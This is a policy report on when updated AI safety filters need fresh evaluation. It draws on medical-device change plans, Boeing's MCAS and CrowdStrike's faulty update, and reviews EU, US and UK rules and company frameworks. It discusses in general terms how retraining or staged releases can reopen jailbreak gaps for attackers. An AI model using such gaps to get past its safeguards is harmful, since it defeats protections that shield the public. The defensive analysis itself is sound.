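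These results do not show that 510(k) is the safer process, since premarket approval is mainly for devices that are more dangerous when they fail. They also do not show whether long chains or recalled predicates increase risk within 510(k). The case against the chains depends more on reasoning about inherited faults than on recall rates, and it is strongest for high-risk devices, where an inherited fault could do the most harm.

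The law on change plans limits one way that chains of predicates can drift. If a predicate has a change plan, a new device must be compared with the predicate's version from before any changes under the plan. As a simplified example, suppose a new device may be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. The predicate detected 95% of cases when the FDA cleared it and 94% after retraining under its plan. A competitor's device must detect at least 93%, not 92%. But if the retrained version later gets its own 510(k) clearance, it can also serve as a predicate, and the minimum falls to 92%.

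Safety filters could drift in the same way, which is another reason to compare every version with the one that red-teamers attacked.

### A change plan for a safety filter

AI developers could write similar plans for their filters and have outside evaluators review them. Like the assessed patching process in the European Common Criteria scheme, this would allow most of the arguments about method to happen before an urgent fix is needed. EU law on AI also makes some allowance for changes planned in advance. For the hypothetical filter, which had a miss rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a plan might look like this:

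| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retraining on newly reported attacks, with the same policy, languages and maximum input length |
| Test data | 3,000 harmful and 20,000 benign prompts that the training team can't see, with some replaced each month |
| Limits | Miss rate shown to be below 1.5%, false-positive rate shown to be below 1.3%, and a written explanation for every stored attack that now gets through |
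| Search for new attacks | A day of automated attacks before release, and 40 hours of red-teaming within a month |
| If a version misses a limit | Record the failure and keep the current version in service |
| Outside the plan | A new underlying model, longer inputs, images, or a different policy on what to block |

The numbers are illustrative, but the test is large enough to check the limits. A version that missed 30 of the 3,000 harmful prompts would pass, because the upper end of the 95% interval for its miss rate, about 1.4%, is within the limit. The developer could release a fix within a day or two, but would still have to return for a fuller review before a change such as using the filter on images.

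The row on searching for attacks has no counterpart in the patient alarm example. A disease does not change its symptoms to avoid the alarm, and although hospitals may see different patients over time, nobody chooses those patients because the latest update handles them badly. A good sample of past episodes is therefore a reasonable guide to future ones, and if the alarm's sensitivity falls by 3 points, it will miss about 30 more episodes in every 1,000. If a filter's miss rate rises by the same amount, however, an attacker who finds one of the new gaps may be able to use it for every request.

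The same difference limits how far an AI developer can copy medical rules on reusing evidence. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) sets conditions for counting patients from an earlier trial as evidence about another model. The models must have the same intended use and similar inputs, medical staff must follow their recommendations to a similar extent, and the earlier and later patients must be comparable. Two versions of a filter could easily meet the conditions on use and inputs, but their attackers may not be comparable, since those who face the second version may have learned from attacks on the first.

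Monitoring after release is also harder for filters than for medical devices. The FDA suggests tracking harmful events separately for each update and deciding in advance when to go back to the previous version. A hospital will usually notice if a patient becomes unstable and no alarm sounds, but an AI developer may never learn that its filter let a harmful answer through. A lack of reported failures is therefore weaker evidence that a filter update worked.

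Going back to an earlier version is also riskier for an AI safety filter than for medical software. If a hospital restores the old alarm software, its faults are no more dangerous than before. But if an AI developer restores an old filter after a failed security update, it reopens the weakness the update was meant to close, and by then attackers may know about it. A change plan for a filter should therefore specify a safer fallback, such as running both versions together or temporarily blocking the affected kind of request.

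## Boeing's MCAS and CrowdStrike's Channel File 291: changes that relied on earlier checks

The rules for certified products, cryptographic modules and medical devices are all meant to stop developers from relying on an evaluation that no longer fits the product. Two well-documented accidents outside AI illustrate what can happen when a developer relies on one anyway. Boeing extended an automatic flight control function on its 737 MAX without updating the safety assessment, and the function later played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers a file that had passed its checks but crashed millions of Windows computers.

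### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The old engines already hung close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a tight, high-speed test turn, pilots felt the control column's resistance decrease as they pulled back, but the certification rules require a smooth transition.

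Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

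Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and it relied on the pilots to correct the problem. After the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes Boeing's assumption that pilots would take one second to recognise the fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over 1 degree in those four seconds, which pilots should be able to overcome.

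The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, where pilots know which fault to expect. The panel found no studies supporting it, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer response times. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House committee, Boeing never told the FAA about this test result.

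The assessment also used a generous probability, one in a thousand, that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. Boeing had to show that the chance of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the system's chance of failure by the chance of those conditions, so the system itself only had to meet a limit of one in 10,000. The panel objected that this was not a standard approach. Whatever its merits, a figure like this needs checking again when a function starts to operate in new conditions.

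### The extension to low speeds

During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to address this by adding low-speed values to the software's table. MCAS could then also operate without the extra load of a tight turn. According to widely published accounts, the maximum stabiliser movement in one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

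The higher limit made the assumption about how quickly pilots would react more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so with a limit of 0.6 degrees it would stop after about two seconds. A pilot who took ten seconds to react would face no more stabiliser movement from that activation than one who took four. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser for about nine seconds, and the slower pilot would face more than twice as much movement as the faster one.

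Boeing decided that high speed was still the critical case and that the safety assessment did not need revising. There is a plausible argument for this, but it depends on the pilots correcting the stabiliser's movement quickly. Aerodynamic force rises roughly with the square of speed, so a 2.5-degree movement at half the speed pushes about as hard as a 0.6-degree movement at full speed. But an aircraft pushed into a dive speeds up, and the force on the stabiliser grows.

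Boeing also concluded that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would rebalance the aircraft after each. This conclusion relied on the same assumption about pilots, which Boeing had not tested with all the alarms that a faulty sensor could set off at once.

A separate analysis of combined failures was falsely reassuring for a different reason. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered one worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives wrong readings. Boeing had already rated this case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. But MCAS made a wrong reading from one sensor much more dangerous, and one failure is far more likely than two. For example, if each sensor independently fails on one flight in 100,000, both will fail on about one flight in ten billion. A change that lets one particular sensor cause a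 disaster makes that disaster about 100,000 times more likely, even though the worst possible outcome is the same.

A filter developer could make the same mistake if it recorded only the severity of its worst known jailbreak. That record would stay the same even if an update cut the work needed for an equally harmful jailbreak from a month to an hour.

### Which documents changed, and who knew

Boeing numbered its successive MCAS software requirements by letter. Revision C contained only high-speed values, and Revision D added the low-speed ones. The panel's findings make it possible to compare the software with the evidence about it when the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017:

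| Document | State at certification |
|---|---|
| MCAS software requirements | Revision E |
| System safety assessment | Not updated beyond Revision C |
| Analysis of combined failures | Based on Revision C and kept inside Boeing |
| Certification plans submitted to the FAA | No description of the low-speed extension |
| Pilots' operating manual | MCAS information removed from the draft |

The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. A reviewer could have seen from the revision letters alone that the evidence was two versions behind. The reviewer could not have told from the letters whether the difference mattered, but would have had a reason to ask.

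The House committee found that on March 30, 2016, hours after the programme's senior leaders approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing said that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight, and the FAA agreed to the removal. That description may have been fair when the sensors worked, but a faulty sensor could activate MCAS in ordinary flight. The programme's chief engineer told the committee that when he approved the design, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

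Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyer wrote to the committee that employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had called it new. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called the report "partisan". This is a reason to be cautious about the report's claims on motives, such as its suggestion that Boeing played down MCAS to avoid more certification work and pilot training. However, the committee quotes the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed the risk of that extra work and training.

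The dispute matters less for the safety assessment, because the international panel reached similar conclusions about the documents. The panel accepts that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but the information was scattered among groups that did not work together, and the certification documents did not make the system's inputs and limits clear. Boeing could therefore have told the FAA about MCAS many times without the right people learning how much the system had changed.

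### What derivative certification left out

The FAA certified the MAX as a derivative of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. Under its "Changed Product Rule", a manufacturer has to assess only the parts of an aircraft that it changes and any parts those changes affect. This is similar to impact analysis under Common Criteria, and it saves a lot of work when most of an aircraft stays the same.

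This review did not cover the angle-of-attack sensors, because Boeing had not changed them from the previous model and MCAS did not affect how they worked. But MCAS now used their readings to move a flight control. The panel recommended that manufacturers also assess "areas affecting a change".

This question would be useful for filters too. Suppose a chatbot has a component that predicts the user's language, and for years the product has used it only to translate menus. An update then uses the prediction to choose which safety classifier checks each request. The component itself is unchanged, but its mistakes, which used to produce a menu in the wrong language, can now send a harmful request to a classifier that doesn't work in the language of the request.

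Similarity to earlier aircraft also reduced scrutiny of MCAS itself, much as clearance by equivalence does for medical devices. Boeing engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had it. But the tanker's version had only the high-speed values, so it was a poor precedent for the extension. The panel also saw important differences in how the two versions worked and thought Boeing should have clearly told the FAA that MCAS was new.

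Boeing justified some exceptions to newer rules by arguing that differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might confuse pilots who moved from one to the other. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots, including the first officer on the second flight that crashed, went straight to it.

The FAA also relied heavily on Boeing employees whom it had authorised to approve work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, while the FAA office overseeing them had a staff of 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA first kept responsibility for the system safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, though it does not object to delegation in general.

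The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new type certificate, so better compliance with them would not have been enough. The rules worked for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft, including its crew.

### What caused the crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reported a high angle of attack, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second.

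The extension probably contributed a great deal, because both flights got into trouble soon after takeoff, not during the high-speed turns for which Boeing had designed the original MCAS. The larger maximum movement also gave pilots less time to respond before the aircraft became hard to control.

Other factors mattered too. The FAA's later review (FAA, 2021) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. Before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic had installed a refurbished sensor. On the aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and helped the crew switch off electrical power to the stabiliser control. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

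An updated assessment might therefore not have prevented the crashes. If Boeing had put 2.5 degrees into the old analysis and kept the four-second assumption, it might well have concluded again that pilots could cope. The FAA also relied on pilots after the first crash. It ordered airlines to update the flight manual with instructions for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement, but left MCAS in service. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

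In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move important flight controls without a command from the pilots, including how those systems can fail. Congress also told the FAA to work with foreign regulators to reconsider how they certify changed aircraft. On the assumptions about pilots, FAA (2022) responds to an advisory committee that wanted the agency and industry to review how system safety assessments deal with human performance and error.

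### CrowdStrike's code and its content

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it see and block activity that an ordinary program could not, but a serious error there can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of update. New sensor releases change the program's code and go through long internal testing, then certification under a Microsoft programme. "Rapid Response Content" consists of patterns for the existing code to look for. CrowdStrike sends this content over the internet in "channel files" to respond to new attacks without changing the code.

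This division is sensible because a company can't put every new pattern through the full release process while attackers are already using the technique. AI developers face the same problem with a newly reported jailbreak. But new data can make a program do things it has never done. Microsoft's certification tests used the channel files current at the time, and later files could make the certified code use parts of memory it hadn't used in those tests.

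In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its code included a template for these attacks, with fields that detection engineers filled in with patterns. CrowdStrike distributed the patterns in Channel File 291. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

The mistake had no effect for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. Any value would match, so the sensor didn't need to read one. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the same mismatch the other way round, with the sensor expecting 20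 fields and the update providing 21.

The Hacker News (2024) reports that the update crippled millions of Windows devices around the world. Many were working again within hours. It took until July 29, ten days after the update, for about 99% of Windows sensors to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

### How the file passed

CrowdStrike had checked the template in several ways, and none of them revealed the missing value:

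| Check | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the template, with 12 test cases | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the template | The test pattern was meant to match any value |
| Earlier patterns used by customers | None used the 21st field |
| Validator run on the new file in July | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

The validator was the only one of these checks applied to the new patterns. It compared them with the template's definition, which contained the error, rather than with what the sensor supplied. A filter developer would have a similar problem if it treated the old version's verdicts as the correct answers when testing a new version, because the new version could match them perfectly while repeating all the old version's mistakes.

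The earlier releases must have been reassuring. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* states that updates between April 8 and April 24 "performed as expected in production", and by July 19 patterns of this kind had been in use for several months. But no machine had ever tried to read the 21st value, so running the April patterns on more machines would have added no evidence about it.

Rerunning the old tests on July 19 would not have helped either, because those tests used their own patterns with the same wildcard. CrowdStrike needed to load the new file on a test computer and let the sensor use it. Even a short test would very likely have found the crash, which happened the next time Windows sent the sensor a relevant notification. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern, even if the template has already passed, and its template tests include a specific value in each field.

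CrowdStrike also changed its sensor software to check that a value exists before reading it, so a similar error in a future file should not crash the computer. MCAS lacked a comparable protection. It did not compare readings from the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. Such a comparison could have stopped it from acting on one wrong reading, even if Boeing's assessment had missed that danger.

### Releasing in stages

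CrowdStrike's other main change was to release new patterns in stages. A small group of machines gets each pattern first. If it causes no trouble, CrowdStrike sends it to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step to see how the machines behave. It can withdraw the pattern if computers crash or detections suddenly increase. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive updates.

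A staged release would have greatly reduced the damage in July, because the fault appeared quickly and was obvious. Staged releases work less well for rare faults. If a pattern crashes one machine in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 machines has about a 10% chance of including a crash. The group would need about 30,000 machines to have a 95% chance of including one.

A staged release of an AI filter is a good way to find crashes, delays and false positives. If a new version starts blocking ordinary coding questions, the first users will complain, and the developer can stop the release before everyone is affected. But users rarely report missed attacks, so a first week without complaints is only weak evidence that the filter catches them.

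A staged release can also leave a known weakness open. If a patched filter protects only 5% of accounts, an attacker who opens a few accounts will probably get the old version on at least one of them. For an urgent patch, running both versions together for all users would avoid this.

Releasing an update in stages is easier to justify when the update makes the filter less strict, as Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology filter did. Users can wait a little longer for fewer false alarms, and fewer people could exploit any new gap during the early stages. The developer would have to choose the first group carefully, though, because attackers could join if membership were voluntary.

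### Two different mistakes

Boeing considered whether the change to MCAS affected its safety assessment and decided it did not. That decision rested on assumptions about pilots that the tests had never examined, so repeating the same kinds of tests would not have corrected it. Someone needed to reopen the assessment and ask whether those assumptions still held at low speed, with one faulty sensor and several alarms sounding.

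CrowdStrike's mistake was simpler. Apart from the flawed validator check, it relied on successful tests of the template and successful use of earlier patterns as sufficient evidence that new patterns would work. A rule that every new file must run on a real machine before release would have been enough to catch the problem, even if no one had foreseen the issue with the 21st field.

Filter developers can make either mistake. If a company retrains a filter but quotes the previous version's miss rate, it can correct the error by running the test prompts on the new version. But if it extends a filter from chat to an agent that can run code, the filter may pass all the old tests even though none of them cover the new dangers, so someone has to decide again what the filter needs to catch.

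The comparison with AI safety filters is limited because neither case involved an attacker. Faulty angle-of-attack sensors triggered MCAS, and CrowdStrike triggered its own bug, which the company and an outside reviewer concluded attackers could not have exploited. When faults occur by chance, engineers can reasonably accept a dangerous condition if it is rare enough, but filter developers can't rely on rarity because attackers will look for the rare condition.

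Engineers could also read the faulty parts line by line, which developers can't do with a retrained neural network. CrowdStrike found the missing value, corrected it and checked that no other template supplied the wrong number of values on any platform. Boeing's engineers could look up exactly how far MCAS would move the stabiliser under given conditions.

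## What AI laws and developers' own policies require when safeguards change

Boeing decided for itself that the extension of MCAS did not require a new safety assessment. AI developers, too, must often decide for themselves whether a change to a safety filter requires one. Laws in the EU and some US states require a new assessment or report after certain changes to an AI system or model. But lawmakers were thinking mainly of changes to the model, and it is often unclear whether a change to the filter alone counts.

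Suppose a developer learns of a new jailbreak one evening, retrains its blocking classifier overnight and deploys it in the morning. The underlying model, the policy on what to block and the rest of the product stay the same. The new classifier has passed the developer's automated tests, but nobody has red-teamed it.

### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. High-risk systems are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, or are used for purposes that can seriously affect people, such as recruitment. Providers must show in a "conformity assessment" that these systems meet the Act's requirements. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because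 of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

*Article 43.4* of the Act (reproduced by myctrl.tools) requires a provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current customer will use the modified system. Under the Act's definition (copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

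The Act's preamble sets a lower threshold than its definition. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, such as a new operating system. Suppose a provider of recruitment software has a filter that blocks hidden instructions in job applications, and retrains it overnight. If the automated tests go well, the provider can argue that the change has not affected compliance. It would be much harder to argue that retraining could not have affected it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but only the definition is binding.

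The provider can avoid this problem by planning the retraining in advance. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation, much as the FDA's change plans do for medical AI. The exemption is for systems that "continue to learn" after release, which the recital describes as adapting automatically, so it may not cover a filter that staff retrain by hand. However, the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes of any kind, so planned retraining should be exempt either way.

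The AI Act is less clear about how detailed the plan must be. Its provisions on planned changes are much shorter than the FDA's guidance, and they leave unclear whether a provider could write only that it will retrain the filter on new attacks.

For most uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider does any new conformity assessment itself and doesn't have to wait for an outside laboratory. This makes a strict reading of the rule less burdensome, but the provider may be the only one to check its own conclusion.

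### When a developer must update its model report

Most of the filters described so far protect general-purpose models, and the rules on high-risk systems don't apply to a model just because it is very capable. Instead, providers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's safety rules. These rules would not apply to a company that makes only guardrails, and the experts who led the drafting assumed they would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

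Before release, the developer writes a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The code counts input and output filters as safety mitigations and requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking.

The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its explanation has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include changes in the model's abilities, access to new tools, serious incidents, and new findings that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. Filter changes are not among them, though the list is not exhaustive. Elsewhere, the code lists mitigations becoming much less effective as a reason for a developer to review its overall safety framework.

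The deadline depends on what led to the update:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The developer learns of a problem, such as a serious incident | Update the report within a reasonable time |
| The developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update | Finish the full risk assessment and the report before releasing the change |
| The developer approves an updated report | Give the EU's AI Office access within five business days |
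| The developer needs longer and is acting in good faith | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report without delay |
| No other event, for the developer's most capable models | Update at least every six months, with exceptions |

The overnight retraining could fall under either of the first two rows. If the reported jailbreak undermined the explanation, the developer can release the fix immediately and update the report within a reasonable time. If the new filter counts as a deliberate change that requires an update, the developer has to finish a full risk assessment before releasing it, and the jailbreak would keep working in the meantime.

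The code's glossary gives some support to the stricter reading. It defines versions with different safety mitigations as different versions of the same model, so changing the filter arguably changes the model. But a deliberate change requires an update only if it materially undermines the explanation, and a patch should normally make the filter stronger. The developer in the example could therefore probably release the new version in the morning.

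Under this reading, a developer that tests the new filter very little may have no grounds for an update, because it may miss regressions that thorough testing would find. The code limits this problem by requiring continuous assessment, including lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that the developer chooses. These evaluations can be automated. The code's examples of trigger points include the passage of time, more training compute and wider access for users. A developer could add "every new version of the filter" to its own list, but the code does not require it to.

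When a full assessment is necessary, the code explicitly allows the developer to reuse the parts of earlier ones that are "still appropriate", but it includes no test for deciding which parts those are. After the overnight retraining, the developer could reasonably keep its evaluation of the unprotected model's biology knowledge, but it would have a much weaker case for keeping the old filter's red-teaming result.

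The six-month rule may not ensure that anyone reviews the accumulated changes. The developer is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and settings it has) have not changed since the last report, and that list does not include mitigations. A developer that retrained its filter three times a month could put 18 versions into service in six months and, if the model stayed the same, arguably owe no scheduled update.

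The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is a template based mainly on the code but slightly broader. Its reasons for a full reassessment include changes to a model's "configurations" and to the assumptions behind the decision to accept the model's risks. A new filter could count as either. For example, if a developer had relied on 400 hours of red-teaming to accept the risk, replacing the filter would change one of its assumptions.

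METR also quotes guidelines in which the European Commission treats all later development of a model by its provider as part of that model's lifecycle, so a provider that changes its filter does not create a new model with new duties. Whether a model counts as new is harder to judge when another company modifies it. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, discusses judging this by measuring changes in the model's abilities or individual answers, or by using indirect measures such as details of how the company altered it. For filters, comparing individual answers seems better, because it would also reveal negative flips.

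### Relying on a similar model that was judged safe

The code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model must either have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, a condition that its own models are presumed to meet.

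The new model must also not raise materially different risk scenarios, and its scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The developer must know of no difference between the models, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for every relevant risk does not need six-monthly updates or outside evaluators. The developer still has to assess the risks before releasing it, and can't skip the evaluation because an earlier model passed.

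The benchmarks measure what the model can do and provide little information about its filter. Suppose a developer releases a slightly less capable model with a classifier it retrained overnight. The new model would easily pass the benchmark condition. If the retraining had made an old attack work again, only the condition on known differences could exclude the model, and the developer would not know about the problem unless it had checked for such attacks.

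The code also makes a generous exception for models released before July 2025, which can become references without a full assessment under the code. Similarly, surgical meshes that predated current US law could support later clearances. The exception matters less as developers retire those older models. A newer model can become a reference for the next one only after completing its own full assessment, which makes chains of such models safer than most chains of cleared medical devices.

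### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

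The overnight retraining would probably not require a new report. The law covers modifications to the frontier model, and retraining a separate, much smaller blocking classifier leaves that model unchanged. The same seems true of a probe, which does not alter the model's weights. But replacing the filter could have a larger effect than a modest model update on which harmful answers users can get.

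The largest developers also decide for themselves what counts as a substantial change, since the law requires them to describe in their frameworks how they will judge this. A company could include major changes to safeguards, and it would then be legally required to follow that broader definition.

SB 53 may more directly affect what developers claim about a filter. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a developer retrains its filter and then says that "our filter withstood 400 hours of red-teaming". That is true of the old filter, but many readers would assume it also applied to the new one. It is uncertain whether a court would consider this misleading. The developer could easily avoid the problem by naming the version that the red-teamers tested.

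New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves the same question open. The act takes effect in January 2027.

### British guidance and company policies

The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards address the problem more directly, but they are voluntary. They recommend that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, collect evidence that they achieve it, and plan before release how to reassess them afterwards. The plan should cover how often to reassess the safeguards and which events will trigger an extra assessment. A newly published jailbreak technique would be an obvious trigger, even if the developer has changed nothing.

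In the overnight case, the developer's obligations depend on the triggers listed in its plan. If the plan listed "any retraining of the classifier", the developer would have to reassess the new version. If it listed only new jailbreaks, the report that prompted the patch would trigger an assessment, and the developer should then test the new filter, since the old one is no longer in service. Choosing triggers before release is useful because the developer is not yet under pressure to ship a particular fix.

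Company policies put more emphasis on when to evaluate the model than on when to evaluate its filter again. METR found that all 12 published policies it reviewed in December 2025 covered safeguards for deployed models, while nine covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. Those evaluations mostly concern whether a model has gained dangerous abilities. The versions in METR's review included these provisions on safeguards:

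| Company | Policy at the end of 2025 | What happens after release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | For models at AI Safety Level 3, fix jailbreaks promptly and regularly check performance against evidence chosen in advance |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Review again if a significant change in deployment conditions means that the report on safeguards no longer reasonably applies |
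| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Update the safety argument if monitoring shows a need, and review material updates internally |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that OpenAI was also looking to develop its framework further.

No provision in the table lists retraining a filter as a trigger. OpenAI's comes closest because its test is whether an existing report still applies, but its examples of changed conditions are changes such as letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights. A developer could argue either that a retrained classifier makes the old report outdated or that the report covered a system of safeguards whose parts would naturally change.

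OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is clearer about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to combine automated tests with in-depth reviews because it increasingly updated models without fully retraining them. The same combination would suit frequent filter updates if the company had a rule for when automated tests are not enough.

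According to the same article, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment does not increase the overall risk. A filter that failed the earlier requirements might then pass on the same evidence, without any improvement. A statement that a filter "meets our requirements" should therefore identify the versions of both the filter and the requirements.

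OpenAI's November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review before it can advance. These checks should catch a filter that works well for employees but not for the public. They help less with the overnight retraining, because a public model has no further stage to reach. Unless OpenAI also reviews changes within a stage, its filter could change many times after the last review.

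### New models with existing safeguards

Developers often reuse safeguards when they release a new model. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 describes the company's approach to safety mitigations as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. For the new model, OpenAI repeated its tests of responses to disallowed requests and known jailbreaks. It also continued to treat the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, a classification that requires strong safeguards under its framework.

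Those tests are good evidence about the model's own refusals, but they don't show whether the filters around it work as well as before. GPT-5.2 may phrase a harmful answer differently from GPT-5, and She and colleagues found that a filter can respond differently to another model's writing. "Largely the same" could mean that OpenAI kept the same classifier, retrained it to the same design, or kept only the general arrangement of filters. A result for GPT-5's filter would be the strongest evidence about GPT-5.2's in the first case and the weakest in the last.

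OpenAI allows this kind of reuse more generally. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU requirements, lists "insights from other deployed models" and monitoring after release among the sources for a risk assessment. Evidence from an earlier model can be very useful. If millions of people have used a filter with GPT-5, for instance, the developer knows a lot about its false alarms, though much less about the attacks it missed.

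### Whether the law should be stricter

The best argument for a stricter duty is that developers currently decide both whether a change matters and how hard to look for problems. A company under pressure to release a fix, or to reduce complaints about false alarms, has a reason to conclude that a change is minor. Outsiders can't easily check this decision because they often don't know the filter has changed. Minor changes can also add up, and neither the European code nor SB 53 requires developers to compare each updated filter with the one that red-teamers originally attacked.

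A duty covering filter updates could take little work to meet if it required only a version number, a short record of the change and a rerun of the automated tests. In Anthropic's experiment on rapid retraining, evaluation took one to two hours. The European code already calls for a changelog with each updated model report, so extending this to filters would not require a completely new system.

The main argument against a stricter duty is that it could delay urgent fixes, as validation delays fixes to cryptographic modules. Developers might hold several fixes for one large update, which would leave weaknesses open for longer and make any regressions harder to trace. A stricter duty could also add paperwork, and one industry objection during the drafting of the European code was that scheduled reports would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents.

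In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The case for requiring documentation first is stronger for training runs than for filter patches. Delaying a run slows development and costs money, but delaying a patch can leave the public with a filter that attackers know how to beat.

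The objection about delay is also much weaker for changes that loosen a filter, since users can wait a little longer for fewer false alarms. A law could require an assessment before such a change and let urgent fixes go ahead with automated tests, followed by a fuller report. The code's deadline of 15 business days for a delayed model report would be a reasonable starting point, since it gives a small red team enough time for a serious search.

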